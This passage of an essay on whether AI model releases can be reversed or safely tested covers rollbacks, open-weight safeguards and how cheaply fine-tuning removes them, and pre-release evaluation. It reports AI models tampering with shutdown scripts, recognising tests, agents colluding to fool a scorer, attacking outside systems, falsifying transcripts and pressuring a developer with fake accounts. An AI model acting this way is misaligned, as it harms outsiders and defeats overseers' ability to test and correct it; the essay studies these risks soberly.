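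OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to developers through its API, but Wu points out that on 17 February the company removed the version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so users who had grown attached to the 2025 model could not get it back. OpenAI could presumably have restored that model if it had kept the weights.

### Complaints about Fable 5

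Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it to the public, so customers had had little time to build anything around it. Anthropic's other models stayed available. People were still annoyed, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) introduced the news with "Well this is nuts".

The safeguards caused a more lasting argument. Users were already complaining before the suspension that the classifiers blocked too much, and the classifier that made Fable 5's return possible blocked even more. Anthropic had also launched the model with hidden limits on how much it would help people develop frontier language models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

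Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever these limits applied. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and interrupt fewer legitimate requests. It concluded that hiding the limits had been "the wrong tradeoff". Ending the secrecy therefore made the safeguard easier to study and attack.

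Parts of this problem are fairly tame, in Rittel and Webber's sense. Anthropic can count how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, adjust it, and count again, without much harm to anyone in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes this kind of repeated tuning. Measurement helps less in deciding how much inconvenience biologists should accept to make an attack less likely, because biologists and the people at risk may disagree.

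### How quickly a developer can reverse a hosted release

A developer can change a system prompt in an evening, cut off access within a day, and return a very large service to older weights in about a day. Adding a safeguard takes longer. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, though its developer spent some of that time persuading the government. If the older versions have the same fault, users may have to wait for a new model, as they did for more than three months in 2025.

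None of these periods includes the time before anyone notices the fault, and withdrawal does not help the people the fault has already harmed. A hosted release is therefore easiest to reverse when the fault is obvious and the model is new. When a fault stays hidden, the model has time to become part of people's work and lives, and withdrawing it then also does some harm.

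## Whether published weights can be recalled or kept safe

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it ran on servers the company controlled, but published weights run on other people's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts that rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer would have less need to recall a model that stayed safe whoever had it, so much of the research on open weights is about building safeguards that last.

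### Why nobody can recall the copies

A downloaded model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. A program loads the weights into memory and uses them to compute answers, which it can do without an internet connection. The developer could supply a program that stops working after a certain date, but anyone with the weights could load them with a different program.

People also make versions that the developer has never seen by fine-tuning a model, compressing it to fit a smaller machine, or merging it with another model, and then upload the result under a new name. If the developer asks Hugging Face to remove the original, these versions stay up until somebody finds them. Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers are developing ways to recognise a model's descendants, such as watermarks in the weights and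 statistical comparisons between models. These may help an investigator work out where a model came from, but they cannot delete it from a private disk.

Changing the licence doesn't affect copies people already have either. DeepSeek published its V4 models under the MIT licence, according to the newsletter *The Week the Race Happened*. That licence lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them. DeepSeek could attach stricter terms to its next model, but people who already had V4 would generally keep their original permissions. Even strict initial terms do little to restrain someone who runs the model offline.

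In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to remove. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks, programmers were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops.

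Meta had in effect attempted a staged release of LLaMA, but it gave the first group the weights, so a single leak ended the restriction for everyone. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could only send requests to a model, so a dishonest partner could have leaked the model's answers but not its weights. No catastrophe followed the LLaMA leak, and in July Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. The leak is good evidence that a developer cannot recall weights, but not that these weights were dangerous.

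Theft can release a model whose developer never meant to share it, and this can be worse than a deliberate release. A developer that plans only to host a model may rely on filters and leave in dangerous knowledge that it could have removed before publishing. The thief may also keep the theft secret, so that defenders have no warning and no access to the model. A hosted release is therefore reversible only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

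Casper and colleagues discuss ways a developer could release something close to a model's weights without losing control of them. The developer could keep some of the layers on its own server, so that the downloaded part would not work alone. But attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions of small models, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. The constant traffic between user and server also slows the model down. Alternatively, the developer could make the model run only on particular secure hardware, but few people have it. Or it could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the roughly seven billion in the smallest LLaMA.

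### The safeguards that stay behind

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model tampered with its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the host's safeguards and 12 per cent with them. These figures cover only the cases that Concordia considered relevant. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no role in designing, running or approving it.

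The safeguards also helped against deliberate misuse. When testers tried jailbreaks and adapted them as they went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves in real use, because Concordia AI found that it often seemed to detect when it was being tested in this way. The testers also accessed the model through an API, so the 40 per cent describes the model as DeepSeek trained it, before anyone had altered the weights.

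Rewriting a shutdown script also endangers honest users. A business that runs the model on its own machines to keep its files private loses DeepSeek's filters. It can install its own if it knows it needs them, but a criminal who downloads the model has no reason to install any.

Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their trained-in safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to other work, and standard tests often missed the change.

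### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge but largely leaves that knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. To study the method safely, they chose biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The team first listed suspicious terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two. For one model they removed all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. For another they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. They trained the models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments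 of words). The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on everything else the team measured.

Next, the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the biology, so this kind of filter should survive the ordinary fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

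O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. The harmless biology dataset and its test questions belonged to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might need experts whom an attacker cannot easily hire.

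Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material helped, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This weakness matters less than it appears, because a person who can find the right text may not need the model's help to understand it.

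A larger limit is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. A filter like this one would presumably do little to stop a model from rewriting its shutdown script. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can help with hacking, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

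### Newer attempts and cheaper attacks

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They think restoring the missing knowledge would be "quite expensive" for an adversary. Later estimates of such costs have been low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

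Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open already leave out data on certain viruses as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues left out all viral proteins. Their largest model became clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at the others. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, for under $80 even with the largest model.

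The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, which removes the barrier O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough and that developers may also have to control access to the data or the model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the most encouraging recent result. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to make the model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The advantage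 over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen long novels. The figure is not comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different subjects, models and tests of recovery. The increase with model size is more important, but nobody yet knows whether it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

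In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust any fixed figure for resistance. They applied six defences to four trained models and kept fine-tuning them on 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On one model, under the most aggressive setting, all six defences made almost no difference by the end. In the best case, a defence kept another model's harmfulness low throughout, but that model was noticeably less capable than the undefended version from the start. Because the defences were all added after training, the result does not refute filtering.

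Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer acts once, before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to keep training. Only the developer faces a one-shot operation in Rittel and Webber's sense. Removing safeguards is close to a tame problem for the attacker, who can check after each attempt whether the model now answers requests it used to refuse, and can delete a ruined copy and start again from the original.

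Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Under one of the 16 open technical problems they list, they say it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to form a meaningful barrier. A price of $80 would stop hardly anyone who had the skill and the data, and it would stop other people only until someone more capable altered the model and uploaded it for anyone to download for free. The difficulty of removing a safeguard protects the public mainly when altered versions are hard to find, so takedowns are more useful when safeguards are also hard to remove.

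### How long the consequences last

Rittel and Webber say that every trial counts when an action is effectively irreversible and its consequences have long half-lives. Publishing weights is effectively irreversible once people have downloaded them. The copies can last indefinitely, but the consequences may not last as long, because an old model that nobody wants to use does little harm.

Running costs limit what people can do with a large model, though they limit casual users more than serious criminals, since an organised gang could rent a suitable server. According to *The Week the Race Happened*, DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which even at one byte each would take up 284 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Open models also tend to compete on price. The newsletter *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reports that US government testers found DeepSeek's V4 more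 cost-efficient than the leading American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

Newer models also displace older ones, because people who want the best model soon switch. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

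Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of harm people do with a model halves every eight months. The total harm over all time would equal about eleven and a half months of harm at the original rate (8 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). By comparison, the faulty GPT-4o update was in use for about five days. Even with a fairly short half-life, then, a release that nobody can withdraw may do far more total harm than one that its developer soon takes back.

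Harm may also fade more slowly than a model's popularity. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Someone who wants such images needs a model that works and does not refuse, and an old one may be enough. If newer models are better guarded, the old one could remain the best choice for criminals for years. If newer open models are at least as dangerous, people will switch to them, and the harm could continue after the old model falls out of use.

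An old model can also become more useful after release. People can connect it to search tools, fine-tune it on better data or give it more time to reason. A developer could therefore be wrong to expect the danger to decline steadily from the day of release.

Repairs outside the model are a better reason to expect the danger to fade, at least in computer security. If a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, every copy of every model that could exploit the flaw becomes less useful to attackers, even though no weights have been recalled. However, customers are often slow to update, and attackers can use the same model to look for new flaws. Other harms have no equivalent repair. For example, a bank can warn its customers about a new kind of fraud, but a warning doesn't reliably stop people from being deceived.

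For fraud and routine hacking, displacement and repair probably shorten the half-life of the consequences from decades to a few years, which is still long for the people affected. How long a model stays in use matters much less if the model could help someone start an epidemic. That person might need it only once, in the first month, and the consequences would continue after everyone had stopped using it. Rittel and Webber's second condition therefore depends on the worst thing people can do with a model as well as on how long they use it.

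### What permanent copies make possible

The benefits of open weights can last as long as the copies do. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT's users, but a developer cannot take back a model that a hospital or researcher has downloaded. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment years later on exactly the same weights, which they often cannot do with a hosted model because its developer may have changed or withdrawn it.

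Outside researchers can also study an open model without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Zloczower and colleagues could attack the models they tested for as long as they liked because the weights were public. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy also counts benefits to defenders, including security teams running models locally and the open-source community building new safety tools.

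Much of this research used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so it supports publishing small models more than it supports publishing the strongest. Glarou and Jaggi found that safeguards became harder to undo as models grew, as did Maiwald and colleagues, but only tests on much larger models can show whether that continues. Outsiders can run those tests only if developers publish such models or provide enough access to modify them. Maiwald and colleagues did not publish their own models, data or fine-tuning code, because they had shown how cheaply someone could restore what they had removed.

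## Whether testing before release can replace trial and error

A developer that finds a serious fault before release does not need a rollback or a takedown. Rittel and Webber argued that engineers can experiment without penalty but planners cannot. If pre-deployment evaluation let AI developers experiment as engineers do, proposition 5 would be much weaker, even for open weights, because a company could make its mistakes in private and release only the models that passed its tests.

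### What developers test

Capability tests measure what a model can do by scoring it on biology questions, programming tasks or practice hacking exercises. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. Behavioural tests check whether a model tends to do things like flatter users or tamper with its own shutdown script when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Good results on one kind of test do not imply good results on another, since a model that cannot give useful answers about pathogens may still praise a user for stopping their medication.

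Outsiders can run any of these tests or review the developer's own evidence, but what they learn depends on the terms of their access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, so the evaluation does not establish that the model is safe in general.

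### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer puts a model through 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That is about 5 per cent when p is 1 in 1,000, and less when p is higher. The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. When no test fails, statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests.

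If people then use the model 100 million times, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 100,000. To lower that upper bound to one expected failure, the developer would need to run about 300 million tests without a failure. Whether that matters depends on how serious each failure is. People can tolerate 100,000 clumsy answers, but even one answer that helps someone start an epidemic would be too many.

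Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a small team writes 3,000 prompts that are variations on 100 ideas, the developer may have only about 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 3 in 100.

It is harder to make tests resemble real use for a general-purpose model than for an engine, because the engine's designer knows what it is for, while the model's developer has to guess most of its uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that safety standards begin by having developers state a system's intended use, and that most standards for AI risk were written with narrower systems in mind. After release, customers will also connect the model to new tools and give it longer tasks, so the failure rate that the developer measured may no longer apply.

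Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation because they do not choose their requests at random. If one prompt in a billion defeats the safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a person who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online. Red-teamers therefore tend to report how much effort they spent without success. Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass within days of the launch. Ten thousand people trying for six minutes each would also spend 1,000 hours, and a popular new model could easily attract that much effort on its first day.

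### Rehearsing misuse before the weights go out

A developer that plans to publish weights can remove some of the guesswork by altering the model as an attacker would and testing the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. It made one version that almost never refused a request and lost little ability, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

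They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged below the "High" level in its safety framework. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually not by much. Its clearest lead was on questions about laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that nobody could look up online. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

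The extra training made little difference in hacking. The altered model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss training that they did not give the other open models, so an attacker could probably get more out of those models than their scores suggest. If gpt-oss had only a small lead even with this advantage, it probably added little to what people could already do. How dangerous gpt-oss could become is less certain, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. They also considered only test scores, although a model that is easier to run or modify could add to the risk without scoring higher. They accept that small additions to the risk can accumulate over a series of releases.

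OpenAI also learned from the rehearsal that one of its safeguards had done little. The company had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, and expected the model to be weaker in biology than o4-mini, a hosted model trained without those cuts. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Like Popper's scientist, OpenAI had refuted a hypothesis without hurting anyone.

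In 2026, Thinking Machines ran a similar but apparently less demanding test on Inkling and its smaller sibling, Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, but does not report training them to be better at biology or hacking. The test therefore simulates an attacker who removes the refusals, but not one who then spends a million dollars teaching the model new skills. The altered versions offered no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models.

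In another set of tests, the company paired harmful requests with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models detected they were being tested. None of them found that the models would add meaningfully to the risks from existing open models, and those that compared safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

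In its account of these tests, Thinking Machines calls Inkling "comparable" to other models but gives no scores and does not name those models, so outsiders have to take its word. OpenAI's researchers published the scores and named the models they compared with gpt-oss, so outsiders can check how close it came to its rivals.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

Tests can give stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model completes a task once, testers know it can do the task, but if it fails, they may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

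In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But this judgment relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, and METR wanted more time, tests and information before it could be more confident.

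The best evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task is its failure at something easy that the task requires. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all of their simulated network attacks. The altered gpt-oss could not complete any of them without hints, which is good evidence that in 2025 it could not have broken into a well-defended company by itself. As models improve, they will fail fewer easy tasks, so developers will have less evidence of this kind.

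### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave well only when it detects one. Concordia AI suspected that DeepSeek's model had often recognised the shutdown tests. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among the limitations of its safety argument that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

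Awareness of this kind also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a badly aligned model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean tests, only 300 could have exposed it, so the upper bound on its failure rate in situations it believes are real rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The developer will not know which tests the model failed to recognise, or whether there were any.

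The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5, which misbehaved in one of the institute's tests, was the most aggressive model they examined and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either explanation would produce the same good score, so rerunning the test cannot by itself settle the disagreement.

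METR's staff came to a similar view of Anthropic's wider evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing.

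If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, its developer will need a different argument for a stronger successor that can. That argument will have to rest on the successor's inclinations or on the safeguards around it, where METR found the evidence weaker.

In November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

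For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a lot of confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

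### Tests that harmed outsiders

More realistic tests, with real software, long tasks and perhaps a working internet connection, are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but in 2026 several became too realistic.

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve because of an oversight. They worked together on ways to fool the scoring program, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

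The agents did not need to break into another company's systems, even to cheat. Within hours, they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the exercises. They attacked because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

Some agents also interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, writes that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators had contained deliberately false output. All the examples they saw were small trials and easy to spot. But developers use such transcripts to judge whether a model is safe, so a model that can falsify them weakens every test that depends on them.

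OpenAI had limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The investigation did not cover how far the agents penetrated Hugging Face or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, over which California has since sued the company.

Other testers had similar accidents. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, during which the model misbehaved in ways that AISI and Anthropic later disagreed about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

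Claude models had also broken into outside systems during four exercises that an evaluation company built for Anthropic. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Being told that they were in a simulation may have made the models less careful, whereas developers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

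*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports the same kind of accident with Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta did not disclose this until 5 August, nearly four weeks after opening the model to the public through an API.

These tests fail Rittel and Webber's condition for a free trial, that the outcome should not matter much to anyone else. Testers can isolate their experiments further, and AISI no longer provides internet access as standard. But a test without internet access shows less about how a model will behave when it has access, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Engineers face less of this trade-off, because an engine runs in much the same way whether or not the test bench resembles a road.

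Some of the damage came from models that nobody outside the company could use yet, so a test just before release may also come too late. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for misalignment risks, regularly reviewing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

The US government has arranged to test some models itself before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that companies could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. President Trump's order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that, later that month, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models and the White House was pressing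 Meta to do the same.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government may have good reason to keep test questions secret, since a company could train its model on them. That does not justify withholding from the public which dangers the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

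"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the framework is voluntary only in name, because the government can threaten companies with export controls. It used those controls to stop Fable 5 three days after launch.

MacCarthy objects most to the apparent exclusion of open-weight models. Some people defend the exclusion on the grounds that testing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards of hosted models too, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. Wallace and colleagues' study suggests a better reply, that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. If the government tests only hosted models, it will skip the releases that developers cannot withdraw.

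### An immediate test but no ultimate one

Proposition 4 is that a solution to a wicked problem has neither an immediate nor an ultimate test. Developers do have immediate tests for many narrower questions. OpenAI could find out within weeks whether its altered model answered biology questions better than o3, much as a chemist can check the structure of a compound. If the model had reached the "High" level, the company could have kept the weights private, and the test would not have harmed the public. Freeway planners have no equivalent test, but because developers do, Rittel and Webber's claim that there are no free trials is too strong for this part of a developer's work.

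Tests before release examine the model, but the developer has to judge the consequences of releasing it. A bad result can be enough to stop a release, but a good one shows only that the testers did not find the faults they looked for. It reveals little about what people will come to depend on, or how criminals will adapt once the model is cheap and familiar. Wallace and colleagues could measure how well gpt-oss found mistakes in a laboratory procedure, but whether OpenAI was right to publish the model depends on what people do with the copies over many years and what they would have used instead.

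## When delaying a release is worth its cost

A developer that cannot tell from tests whether a model is safe to publish can put off the decision until it knows more. While it waits, people who would have used the model go without it, and a competitor may publish something similar. Publishing at once has a less obvious drawback. If the developer learns next month that the model is dangerous, it can no longer choose to keep the weights private. In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness preservation worked out how to count the loss of such a choice.

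### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government can wait and develop the land in ten years, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of development must cover both the ordinary costs and the value of the lost chance to decide with better knowledge, which economists call option value. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) similarly shows that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

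Neither result depends on disliking risk, and under both, a good enough project should still go ahead even if it is irreversible. Rittel and Webber say that every irreversible attempt counts, and option value is a way of estimating how much it counts.

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is considering the next two periods, each a few months long. To use illustrative numbers, the model benefits the public by 10 in each period that people can use it. There is a 0.2 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing its weights does 80 in harm to the public, whenever the developer publishes. Publishing now gives the public 20 in benefits and an expected harm of 16, for a net gain of 4. That is better than never publishing, so a simple comparison of benefits and harms favours publishing.

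If the developer instead waits one period, learns the truth and publishes only a safe model, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. All of this value comes from what the developer learns, because if it learned nothing, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, and it would do better not to publish.

A hosted release does better still. The developer runs the model on its own servers, finds out during the first period whether it is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. If this holds the harm to 10, the expected value is 16. Changing the assumptions about waiting gives quite different results:

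| Situation | What the developer does | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | Publishes the weights now | 20 − 0.2 × 80 | 4 |
| Basic case | Waits one period and publishes only if the model is safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Basic case | Hosts the model and withdraws it after one period if it is dangerous | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 10) | 16 |
| Waiting reveals only half the dangerous cases | Waits, then publishes unless it has found a danger | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 1 |
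| A rival publishes an equal model after one period | Waits and publishes only if the model is safe | 8 − 0.2 × 80 | −8 |
| The same rival, but defenders cut the loss to 10 | Waits and publishes only if the model is safe | 8 − 0.2 × 10 | 6 |

These sums give a benefit now the same value as a benefit later, and count a one-in-five chance of losing 80 as no worse than a certain loss of 16. The hosted figure is also correct only if the fault shows up within one period. The ranking can change if the chance of danger is lower. At 10 per cent, publishing now is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9.

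The sums also combine different people's gains and losses. Rittel and Webber would object that people disagree about what counts as a gain, and that the people who profit from a plan are often not the ones it hurts. A developer that collected all the benefits but bore only a tenth of the harm would value publishing now at 18.4 and waiting at 8.

### What the developer has to learn while it waits

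If waiting reveals only half the dangerous cases, the developer still publishes a dangerous model one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 1, less than publishing immediately. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if it reveals more than about 71 per cent of the dangerous cases. That is hard to achieve with tests that mainly find the faults their designers thought to look for.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that better information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A. Myrick Freeman pointed out in *The Quasi-Option Value of Irreversible Development* (1984) that people sometimes learn only by developing, and the value of information can then favour going ahead. OpenAI makes much the same point about AI when it defends iterative deployment. But a developer can usually learn from a hosted release, so Freeman's argument supports hosting a model more than publishing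 its weights.

A developer that delays a release can also watch what people do with similar models that other companies have released. In that case, another company still runs the experiment on the public, and the cautious developer benefits from the results.

A developer that announces a delay should be able to say what it expects to learn from it. OpenAI did this fairly well when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, since it asked for time to run safety tests and then published the results.

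### What people lose while they wait

The benefits lost through delay are easy to underestimate because the people who would have received them are hard to identify, as with Wildavsky's blocked vaccine. If the model in the example were worth 15 per period instead of 10, publishing now would yield 14 and waiting would yield only 12, even if waiting revealed every danger.

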